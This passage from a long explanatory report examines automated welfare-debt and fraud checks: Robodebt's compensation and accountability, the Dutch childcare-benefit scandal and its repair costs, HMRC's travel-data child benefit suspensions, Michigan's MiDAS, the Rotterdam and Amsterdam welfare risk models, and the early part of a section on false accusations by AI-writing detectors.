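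Beach approved the second settlement on June 23, 2026. About 125,000 people have registered, just over a third of those eligible. Those who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving harm. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show the debt caused them some other loss. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment and receive up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness, up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm, and compensation for financial losses. People can also claim if Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them and they then became mentally ill.

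An individual assessment requires evidence. One objector told the court that people in severe hardship often couldn't afford medical help at the time and so have no records of the harm. The judge replied that the administrators would take missing documents into account. That may work, but the objection is serious because the people the scheme hurt most may be the least able to prove it. They will also wait longest, since Services Australia expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and the first individual ones in mid-2028. Any compensation money left over goes back to the government.

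Some of the money goes to people who were never flagged. Omni Bridgeway, which financed the appeal, asked for A$71.25 million of the compensation. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the judge allowed the company A$35 million, about six times what it had invested, and that it has since appealed that amount. If the A$35 million stands, lawyers, administrators and the funder will receive up to A$117 million of the A$660.5 million in the two settlements, or about 18%. That is a large share, but the judge accepted that there might have been no second settlement without the funder.

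Private debt collectors also earned money from the scheme. The New Daily (2023) reported that three companies received A$11.6 million for pursuing nearly 300,000 debts. The government had referred A$955 million in debt to collectors, who recovered only A$97 million.

### Who paid

Claimants paid first, handing over A$751 million that the government had no right to demand. Many went without that money for years. They also lost time, sleep and, in some cases, their health, and only some of them will be compensated for these losses. The people who died, and most of those who never registered, will get nothing more.

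Taxpayers also paid for Robodebt. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme cost A$971 million to set up, run and unwind. Savings reduced the net cost to about A$565 million, according to the page of the Commission's report that the minister Bill Shorten read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The second settlement could raise the net cost to about A$1.1 billion. The government had expected the package to save A$1.7 billion.

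The officials responsible have faced much lighter consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. Curtis, in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*, reports that the NACC reasoned that the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct and that the NACC itself could not impose sanctions. The NACC later reversed its decision and began an investigation in April 2025.

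In March 2026, the NACC (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four of corruption, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services.

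Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result. The NACC said it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because criminal courts can't use key admissions that witnesses made during its investigation. Workplace discipline also has limits, and the Royal Commission had asked for changes to the law so that the public service could formally declare that former staff and agency heads had broken its rules.

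Beach described this as moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences. He wrote that ministers and departments had been "insulated and detached" from what Robodebt might do to people. He thought that automation makes the problem worse, and hoped that those who design and control generative AI would learn from it. Making the government pay compensation only partly solves the problem, because the payment can come long after the decision. The second settlement came more than eleven years after Morrison signed the paper, and a government of the other party had to pay it.

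## How were Dutch parents branded as fraudsters, and what has repair cost?

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back the childcare benefit it had paid them. Unlike Robodebt, which went wrong in a single calculation, the Dutch scandal had several causes: a computer model that scored claims for risk, investigations that treated whole groups of parents as suspects, a blacklist, and a reading of the law under which a small error could cost a family a full year's benefit. The model did discriminate, but most of the financial damage came from what officials did to parents once they suspected them.

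Working parents in the Netherlands get a benefit that covers part of what they pay a nursery or childminder. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and how much care they expect to need, and works out the correct amount after the year ends. Even careful parents may therefore have to repay some of it.

### The risk model

In 2013 the authority began using a model to choose which claims its staff would check by hand. Developers had trained the model on earlier claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and staff examined the claims with the highest scores. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, found that staff received no explanation of a high score, so they had to look for something wrong without knowing why the model had flagged the claim.

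One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, since officials did not need a parent's nationality to assess the risk. It also found that the tax authority had kept the second nationalities of 1.4 million Dutch citizens long after it should have deleted them, and that staff had used nationality when looking for organised fraud. In one case they looked up every applicant with Ghanaian nationality because they suspected a much smaller group.

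Amnesty also warned of a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing. Extra checks on foreign parents turn up more of their mistakes, and a model trained on the results will then score those parents as even riskier.

The model estimated the chance that a claim was incorrect, and most people who make a mistake on a form are not cheating. A claim could therefore deserve a high score even though the parent was honest. The consequences for that parent depended on what officials did when they found a mistake.

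### Group investigations and a blacklist

Also in 2013, Dutch media revealed that a gang had helped people from Bulgaria collect benefits they had no right to. Politicians demanded a crackdown, and the tax authority set up a team to pursue "facilitators", such as childminding agencies that it suspected of organising fraud. The team could have the benefits of an agency's customers stopped before they were asked for proof. Officials began by assuming that about 80% of the parents in such a group were cheating, but they had not measured the rate. Evidence that an agency committed fraud is only weak evidence that its customers did, because they may never see its accounts.

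In the best-known case, the authority stopped payments in 2014 to parents who used an agency in Eindhoven. The National Ombudsman (2017) examined the authority's treatment of 232 of these parents in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), sharply criticised the authority and recommended compensation. A government-appointed committee later described the group's treatment as "institutional bias".

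The tax authority also kept a blacklist of people it suspected of fraud, which held about 270,000 names when the authority shut it down in 2020. The list covered taxes as well as benefits, and many people did not know they were on it. According to the data protection authority, staff were instructed to judge the risk of fraud partly by people's nationality and appearance.

Officials also labelled some parents as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. Officials wrongly applied the same label to people receiving other benefits, such as help with rent, and about 4,800 of them have received compensation, according to the finance ministry's progress report on the repair scheme (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026).

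### A whole year's benefit for a small error

Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 in a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parents must pay €2,000. They can prove payments of only €11,500, perhaps because they gave the childminder some cash. The tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid the full cost had no right to any benefit for that year, so it would reclaim all €10,000. If it had reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs they could prove, they would have had to repay about €417.

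The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted this reading for years, so an appeal could fail even when everyone agreed that the family had used the childcare and paid for nearly all of it. The court abandoned the reading only in October 2019. In 2021 its judges published a review of their own rulings and acknowledged that they had kept to the strict reading for too long.

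Heikkilä (2022), in *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe over risks of using algorithms*, describes the case of Chermaine Leysner, a social work student with three children under six. In 2012 she received a letter demanding that she repay her childcare benefit going back to 2008, a total of more than €100,000. She thought at first that it was a mistake and would soon be cleared up, but the ordeal lasted nine years. Although she worked as much as she could, her son sometimes went to school with a hole in his shoe.

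### How much the algorithm contributed

Leysner's letter came a year before the risk model, and the repair scheme also covers private debts from as early as 2006. The model therefore cannot have caused those early cases, and the harsh treatment of parents would have continued without it.

The ministry's test for recognising victims points the same way. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from the state secretary in charge of repair, lists five signs that officials were biased against an individual parent:

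- they stopped the benefit without assessing the case individually
- they demanded too broad a range of documents
- they ran a "zero tolerance" investigation
- they noticed that information was missing and did not ask for it
- they refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity

A parent can meet every one of these without ever having had a high risk score.

*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts. A fuller parliamentary inquiry in 2024 reached a similar verdict and warned that it could happen again. Amnesty put more weight on the model, and it has a strong case on discrimination. By the end of 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 complaints from parents, finding indirect discrimination in 27, direct discrimination in one and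 none in three. People who complain are not a random sample, and the tally does not separate the effects of the model from those of the investigations. Still, losing 28 of 31 cases shows that the tax authority's problem goes beyond a few bad decisions.

The model influenced which parents came under suspicion, and the size of their debts depended largely on how the law was interpreted. If the authority had picked claims at random, foreign parents would no longer have faced extra checks, but any parent with a missing receipt could still have lost a year's benefit. If it had kept the model and reclaimed only the money parents could not account for, it would still have discriminated, but many of the ruinous debts would have been a few hundred euros.

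### The repair scheme

The government decided in 2020 to compensate the victims, and expected several thousand. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied and the ministry had recognised 43,753 of them as victims.

Each applicant gets a quick check and then a full assessment, in which a case worker goes through the records year by year and listens to the parent's account. A recognised parent receives compensation for material damage, set at 25% of the amount wrongly withheld or reclaimed, and €500 for distress for every half-year between the first bad news and the final decision. Someone who lost €10,000 and waited ten years would get €2,500 for material damage and €10,000 for distress. Adding the original €10,000 brings the total to €22,500, which the scheme's minimum raises to €30,000.

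About 60% of recognised parents received the €30,000 minimum. The average is about €40,400, and 1,864 parents got more than €90,000. The formula adds money for each half-year of waiting, but further delay costs the ministry nothing while a parent's calculated sum remains below the minimum, so it has less financial reason to settle those cases quickly.

Other schemes cover the rest of the family and the debts that grew out of the original one.

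| Scheme | What it provides | Reached by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main award | At least €30,000 | 43,301 parents |
| Children | Up to €10,000, depending on age | 115,368 children |
| Former partners | €10,000 | 5,261 people |
| Debts to public bodies | Cancellation | About €1.06 billion |
| Arrears on private debts | Payment to the creditor | €215.8 million |
| Further damage | Compensation for losses such as a job, home or health | 3,348 parents |

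The debt scheme excludes informal loans because the ministry says it often cannot separate arrears from the original sum. A parent who borrowed from a sister therefore has to recover the underlying loss through the other schemes, while a parent who borrowed from a bank may get help from this one.

Repair had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of written answers to members of parliament. About a quarter of that, just over €1.7 billion, was spent on the main awards. The money comes from the general budget, so taxpayers are paying. The ministry had budgeted €11.3 billion in all, and the most expensive year, 2027, is still to come. In March 2026 it expected to need no more than €11.6 billion. By October the budget was approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen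 wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, though state secretary Sandra Palmen expected to stay within it.

The organisation that does the work had 1,889 full-time posts filled at the end of 2025, or one for every 23 recognised parents. Parents gave the full assessment an average mark of 7.1 out of 10. They were less happy with the objection procedure, to which 41% gave a failing mark in the last quarter of 2025.

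### Victims the scheme missed

The repair scheme also makes errors when it sorts people. The quick check turned away 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all recognised victims. The ministry reasonably explains that the full assessment allows more time and information, but 5,286 people gave up after the quick check rejected them. Roughly four in ten of those who carried on were found to be victims. If the people who gave up were similar, more than 2,000 victims are missing from the count. The number missing may be lower, because people with weak claims had more reason to stop.

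Parents whose damage exceeds the main award have to apply again. In January 2025 a government commission advised simplifying this stage into two routes with one set of fixed amounts, and the cabinet adopted this advice, according to a letter published by Tweede Kamer (2026). On one route, parents tell their story to a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which works out the damage. On the other, they list their losses themselves on a government website. The foundation's settlements have averaged about €76,000 on top of the main award.

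Four in five parents choose the foundation, and it can't keep up. In September, Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that the foundation was closing about 300 cases a month and needed to close at least 675. At 300 a month, the 7,250 cases it had in July would take two years even if nobody else applied. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), Palmen's letter introducing the latest progress report, describes the website route as having gained momentum. That route is faster, but only about 75 parents had signed a settlement through it by early July. The ministry aims to finish the financial part of the repair by the end of 2027, but it will probably miss that target, and a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil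 concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

Parents whose losses exceed the fixed amounts can ask for an individual calculation. They have to make a plausible case that the benefit problems caused each loss, and show how large it was. This is normal in a claim for damages, but it puts the burden of proof back on people who got into trouble because they could not produce old paperwork.

### Parents it may have paid by mistake

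In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims. Its evidence came from internal emails and memos and from seven people close to the operation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

The dispute is over whether the tax authority wrote to parents before stopping their benefit. The ministry recognised many parents because the authority appeared not to have done so, which would have denied them a chance to respond. Officials warned from the start that many of these parents had received letters, and that a database recorded the letters. NRC's sources said successive state secretaries knew of the database and blocked its use because they feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again. The ministry answered that people had widely assumed the records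 were incomplete, and that it had chosen to believe parents who said they had received no letter.

Early in 2026, government auditors concluded that the database was reliable. The ministry conceded in its progress report that failing to use it might affect the lawfulness of the spending.

If NRC is right, at most about 55% of recognised parents were victims, and the main awards to the others came to at least €600 million. Palmen rejected the story on July 3 as incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the database shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied. A missing letter was also never enough by itself for someone to be recognised as a victim, though it could support a finding of bias, usually alongside other facts and the parent's own account. To find out how many awards depended on a missing letter, the ministry would have to repeat every full assessment.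 She refused because this would delay the operation and frighten parents who have been promised they will not have to repay the money.

Palmen is right that nobody can count undeserving parents by searching a database for letters. But if the records do not show how many awards were wrong, she cannot conclude from them that 20,000 is too high. The ministry could get a rough estimate without reopening every case by reassessing a few hundred randomly chosen files, with the parents' consent and a guarantee that nobody would lose money.

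Some overpayment is defensible, because turning away a parent whom the state has already ruined is worse than giving €30,000 to someone who does not qualify. A stricter test would have turned away more of those parents. That justifies giving parents the benefit of the doubt, but not ignoring evidence that could have removed the doubt. The ministry also treats parents unevenly. It now uses the database in objections and court cases, so a parent still fighting a rejection may face evidence that the ministry never used against parents it recognised earlier.

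### Why penalty payments stopped working

Under Dutch law, when an agency misses a legal deadline for a decision, the person waiting can send it a formal notice, after which it may owe a penalty for the delay. If it still does not decide, a court can set a new deadline with a further penalty. By the end of 2025, the repair organisation had paid more than €59 million in penalties. Courts had ordered it 17,937 times to decide by a set deadline, and it had missed that deadline 14,083 times.

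On June 3, 2026, the Council of State concluded that the penalties were no longer an effective incentive. Palmen, whose letter describes the ruling, called this worrying and admitted that the system had been unable to handle so many parents in time and had therefore not complied with the law.

Making an operator pay for its failures encourages it to take more care only if it can do better and the cost is a burden to it. It is not clear that either condition held here. The organisation had trouble finding senior lawyers, and its recruitment drives had little effect. An attempt to speed up the handling of objections by hiring a private firm also failed, partly because of computer problems. The €59 million in penalties was only about half a percent of the repair budget, which taxpayers fund. The penalties did compensate some parents for waiting.

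### Who faced consequences

Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, resigned in December 2019. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, and Lodewijk Asscher, who had been minister of social affairs, stepped down as leader of the Labour Party. Prime minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office until 2024.

The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality and €3.7 million over the blacklist. Such fines go to the treasury, so the state was largely paying itself. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation.

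The question of criminal liability has since returned. In the spring of 2026, the finance ministry rediscovered a "data vault" with tens of millions of documents about the scandal, according to Nieuws.nl's *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis* (2026). It held sensitive documents that the parliamentary inquiry had never received. Dagblad010's *Gedupeerde ouders en ondernemers doen aangifte vanwege datakluis* (2026) reports that in late August, groups representing hundreds of parents and business owners filed a criminal complaint accusing officials of withholding or embezzling evidence, an offence that carries up to four and a half years in prison. Eelco Eerenberg, another state secretary at the ministry, would not report his officials to prosecutors unless it became clear that someone had deliberately withheld the documents, according to Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026).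 Outside investigators are to examine first whether anyone did.

Palmen was a lawyer at the tax authority during the scandal. In 2017 she wrote in a memo that the authority had treated the Eindhoven parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

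## Have later benefit checks done better?

Britain repeated one of Robodebt's mistakes in 2025. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, stopped child benefit for almost 24,000 families whose travel records suggested they had emigrated, and left them to prove they were still entitled to it. About 60% of the families were still entitled. HMRC's check was based on a sensible idea, and the agency began to correct its mistake within weeks, whereas the Australian government took years.

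### What travel records can show

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. A parent who claims for a newborn may not hear from HMRC again until the child is 16, so a family that moves abroad without reporting it can keep receiving payments for years. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find such families using Home Office travel data.

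Airlines send the Home Office passengers' details before each flight. The Home Office compared these with a list of claimants and flagged those who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. But the records show only who intended to fly, so someone who cancels at the last minute may appear to have left. The check also used only flight data, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned.

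HMRC tested the idea in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, of whom the Home Office flagged 4,262. HMRC dropped 79 for reasons such as an existing enquiry. Experienced staff then searched the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), and removed another 527 people who evidently still had jobs in the UK. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and found 2,245 of them ineligible. The flags were therefore correct in 54% of cases before the payroll check and 61% after it.

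The travel data wrongly flagged only about 1% of the eligible people in the sample. But HMRC found only about 1% of the sample to be ineligible, so nearly half the flags were wrong. HMRC knew that the data could not establish where anyone lived, and the pilot succeeded largely because staff treated a flag as a reason to investigate further. Even then, HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, before asking the claimant anything.

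### What HMRC changed after the pilot

HMRC had planned to staff the full scheme with people experienced in checking tax credits, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. It decided that the payroll check required too much judgement for the temporary staff to do at the start. At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC moved the check to the end of the process, so that it came after payments had been stopped. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risk of the change.

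Another change was accidental. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the data for the full scheme went back five years, which HMRC noticed only after the scheme had started. The longer period made the scheme more likely to flag parents over an absence that had ended before their child was born.

HMRC also sent a longer form to anyone whose recorded trip was to the European Economic Area, probably the majority. The form had 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot, and HMRC had not tested it. Parents had to supply documents such as bank statements, a letter from the child's school and medical records. The Irish Times' *Northern Irish parents have child support payments frozen in error* (2025) describes Mark Toal, a nurse in Belfast, whose family had flown to and from England through Dublin in 2022 because it was cheaper. In October 2025 HMRC wrote that it had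 stopped his child benefit, apparently because its data showed the family's flight home to Dublin but not their journey back over the land border.

Others had not travelled. One family's child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. A woman who missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis also lost her benefit.

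HMRC had rated the risk of wrongly flagging families as "remote" and "tolerable", and the severity of the harm as "minimal", according to documents quoted in The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*. In its equality assessment, HMRC also expected the scheme to affect less than 1% of recipients, who would face a small administrative burden. But 1% of 6.9 million families is 69,000, and the pilot had already shown that nearly half the flags were wrong.

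The problem in Northern Ireland was visible in the pilot too. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, suggested to MPs that the pilot had included too few Northern Irish cases to reveal it, probably only 140, according to the transcript of the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026). The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* reports that error rate for Northern Irish families. If both numbers are right, about 110 of the 140 flags were wrong, compared with about 64 at the pilot's overall error rate. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the sample was big enough to reveal the problem, but apparently nobody looked at Northern Ireland separately. In the full scheme, HMRC opened enquiries into 826 people there, and 744 of them turned out to be eligible.

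HMRC started slowly in August and sped up in September. By mid-October so many claimants had called that something was clearly wrong, and journalists were asking questions. HMRC nevertheless opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning October 20, more than in any other week, before stopping at the end of the month. It then ran a simplified payroll check on the open cases and restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. Other parents could confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents.

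Moving the payroll check caused many of the errors, but not all of them. Even without the 5,327 people whom the later check cleared, about half of the completed enquiries would have been into eligible families, compared with 39% in the pilot. The accidental five-year window may explain some of the difference. HMRC attributes the difference to the telephone route, which probably let some ineligible people keep their benefit.

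### Why the published error rate changed

In January 2026 John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, told MPs that HMRC had confirmed 71% of the families as eligible and just under 5% as ineligible. By March the figures were closer to 60% and 40%. That September, Marks (2026) gave a corrected history in a letter to the Treasury Committee.

| Date | Confirmed eligible, as first reported | Confirmed eligible, corrected | Ineligible share of closed cases, corrected |
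|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 8% |
| February 2026 | – | 13,700 | 41% |
| July 2026 | – | 14,400 | 39% |

A recording error caused part of the change. HMRC had counted people it screened out at the start without opening an enquiry, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises HMRC's March letter. Its early totals of wrongly suspended families therefore included people whose payments had not been suspended. For Northern Ireland, HMRC had undercounted, reporting 346 enquiries instead of more than 800.

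Timing mattered more for the ineligible share. A parent who is still in the UK and suddenly loses money has a strong reason to call, so HMRC can close the case quickly. Someone who has moved to Spain may never reply, so HMRC has to wait before ending the claim. As a result, the first cases to close mostly involved eligible families. Anyone who took the December figures as final would have concluded that the scheme had caught almost no ineligible claimants.

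The later figures have a different weakness, which is that most of the findings of ineligibility seem to be based on people not replying. Marks told MPs in January that the remaining open cases were people who had not responded to letters or calls and whom HMRC therefore deemed to have left the country. Between December and February, the number of people classed as ineligible rose from 1,000 to 9,600. A failure to reply is real evidence, since most parents in the UK would notice that their benefit had stopped. But it is weaker evidence for someone who is ill, has moved house or finds official letters hard to read. In the pilot, about 14% of the findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal, The Detail reports. In the full scheme, the number of people classed as ineligible had dropped by about 300 by July, to 9,300.

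A claimant can also be ineligible without having cheated. According to the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, most child benefit overpayments arise because people don't report a change in their circumstances, and HMRC has no breakdown of how many of these claimants were dishonest.

In the audit's April 2026 figures, 38% of the 23,794 cases were ineligible, 59% were either confirmed eligible or cleared by the payroll check, and the rest were still open. A National Audit Office press release refers to "over 8000" eligible claimants who lost payments without warning. That figure seems to leave out the 5,327 people cleared by the payroll check, whose payments HMRC had also suspended. Counting both groups gives more than 14,000.

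### £3,200 in compensation

HMRC apologised and paid eligible families the benefit it had withheld. Separately, it offered compensation to anyone who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of £63. About one in 280 of the wrongly suspended families received compensation. HMRC estimates that the same 23,794 enquiries saved £60 million.

When auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC cited the low compensation bill and the low number of complaints. But people who have their money back may not think £63 is worth filling in more forms. Claimants made more than 22,500 calls about the scheme, which suggests that it caused more trouble than HMRC compensated them for. If each wrongly suspended family suffered only £50 worth of lost time and worry, the total harm was £720,000, and HMRC's compensation covered less than 0.5% of it.

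HMRC's measure of success leaves out this harm. Before the full scheme began, HMRC estimated a return of £14 for every £1 spent, mostly from the travel check, when the government normally expects at least £3. The calculation compares the fraud and error prevented with what the government spends on preventing it. It doesn't count the time parents spend looking for old boarding passes, so making them do the checking looks efficient.

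Still, the National Audit Office thinks such checks are worth doing, and it recommended that HMRC keep trying new methods while managing the risks better. If each pound saved counts as a pound of good, the £60 million saved outweighs the harm unless wrongly suspended families suffered, on average, more than about £4,200 worth of harm each. Some families may have suffered that much, but it is hard to believe the average was so high.

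The savings do not justify stopping payments before asking for evidence. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children gets about £195 a month. If all 9,300 ineligible claimants had two children, paying them for an extra month while warning them would have cost about £1.8 million, or about 3% of the savings, and HMRC could have tried to recover it. In return, HMRC could have asked more than 14,000 eligible families for evidence before stopping their benefit.

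### The second attempt

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 and now gives claimants a month to reply before it suspends payments, and another month before it decides whether to end the claim. Claimants must provide two kinds of evidence instead of four, and since April they can send it online. HMRC again checks payroll records at the start, and the Home Office also uses ferry and Channel Tunnel records. HMRC excludes Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the absence.

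These are improvements, though the payroll check does not help parents who are self-employed or have no job. By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of the claimants in the closed cases ineligible. If eligible families again reply first, the ineligible share will rise as the slower cases close.

The September letter also shows that HMRC is still under pressure to flag more people. Marks expects the scheme to save less over five years than the £350 million forecast. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to look for absences over a longer period. It would exclude absences that ended before the claim began and avoid investigating people twice for the same reason. Those safeguards address known errors, but HMRC would also have to ask people to document older trips.

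*HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) is an inquiry by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee into how government should manage the risks of trying new anti-fraud methods. Dunton (2026) reports in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* that the committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, called HMRC's method promising but its first rollout "poorly managed".

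### Michigan's automated fraud findings

A British parent who did not answer HMRC could lose a benefit, but a person in Michigan who did not answer the unemployment agency could be found to have committed fraud. The agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, before Robodebt, and for almost two years used it to decide fraud cases without human review.

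MiDAS compared people's claims with what employers had reported. If the two conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that people had stopped checking once they were back at work. The questionnaire included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. As a federal appeals court described in *Cahoo v SAS Analytics* (2019), the system could automatically treat a claimant who did not reply within ten days as a fraudster. Some of the conflicts were false, and arose because the system had spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt later did over a year.

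The penalty was up to four times the supposed overpayment, plus 12% interest. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest, and the state could take it from their wages or tax refunds. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings, it reversed about 93% of them.

The state refunded about $21 million, but compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the state had seized, sued with others in 2015. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that they had sued too late. In 2022 it ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, seven years after the case began.

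Claimants in the *Cahoo* case also sued companies that had worked on MiDAS, including FAST Enterprises, which built it, and SAS, which supplied fraud-detection software. In 2019 the appeals court let a due-process claim against agency officials proceed. The state, and therefore taxpayers, paid the $20 million in Bauserman's case.

### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

HMRC and Michigan both used fixed rules, but Rotterdam used a model trained on past investigations. Until 2021 the city scored about 30,000 welfare recipients a year for their risk of breaking welfare rules and used the scores to help choose whom to investigate. Journalists from WIRED and Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and described it in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' impressions. Being a woman, having children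 or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. The model was also not very good at finding people who had broken the rules. Rotterdam stopped using it after the city's auditors criticised it.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems, as Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) recount in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The developers used only 15 pieces of information, left out sex and nationality, and chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. They trained Smart Check on about 3,400 earlier investigations and measured whether it wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

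Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged migrants more often even though it left out nationality, because other information can stand in for it. The developers then changed how much weight each past case had in the training data, which greatly reduced the difference. In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on real applications for three months. It now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned it that November.

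A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from early on because it thought the city should not begin by treating applicants with suspicion. That objection would have applied even to a perfectly even-handed model, so the pilot did not settle it. The pilot did show that a correction that works on old cases may fail on new ones. Amsterdam learned this before it had relied on the model for years, and it stopped the project.

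## How often do AI-writing detectors accuse students wrongly, and what follows?

Amsterdam tried its model on real applications before relying on it. A university can't as easily test an essay detector on its students' recent essays, because it doesn't know which ones are honest. Researchers get around this by running detectors on writing from before November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and counting every flag as a false positive. In these tests, the best commercial detectors now wrongly flag at most about 1 essay in 300 at their strictest setting, far fewer than the detectors of 2023 did. But they can't reliably distinguish an essay that a student wrote and AI polished from one that AI wrote entirely, and a university's rules may treat the two cases very differently.

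### How detectors work

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. After "the cat sat on the", it gives "mat" a high probability and "parliament" a very low one. Early detectors ran an essay through such a model and measured how well it predicted the words the writer had chosen. The usual measure is perplexity. If the model gave the n words of an essay the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

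perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity is higher when a text's words are less likely. If every word had a 1 in 10 chance, the perplexity would be 10. Chatbots tend to pick likely words, so their prose usually has low perplexity. Some detectors also measure burstiness, roughly how much the sentences differ from one another, because people tend to vary their sentences more than chatbots do.

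Low perplexity only shows that prose is predictable, and people write predictable prose too. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British think tank HEPI, points out that careful second-language writers often rely on a limited vocabulary and a few familiar sentence structures. Students who have learned a standard essay structure may also write predictably, and so may anyone whose editor replaces odd phrases with common ones.

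Many current detectors are classifiers, which learn from large collections of human and machine writing. The research organisation Epoch AI describes three commercial detectors. Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness. Pangram doesn't use perplexity, and its developers repeatedly look for human texts that it gets wrong or nearly wrong and train it further on them. A classifier can detect subtler signs than predictability, but it may also treat a style that some honest students share as a sign of machine writing, and its score doesn't show which features of the essay produced it.

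### The detectors of 2023

The best-known evidence against detectors comes from a 2023 study of early ones. Liang and colleagues gave several detectors essays that non-native speakers had written for the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which restates the study, reports that the detectors classed more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The essays that all the detectors got wrong had especially low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their wording.

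The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the detectors flagged fewer of them. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary in the American children's essays, the detectors flagged more of them. An honest student could therefore have lowered the risk of being flagged by having ChatGPT rewrite the essay.

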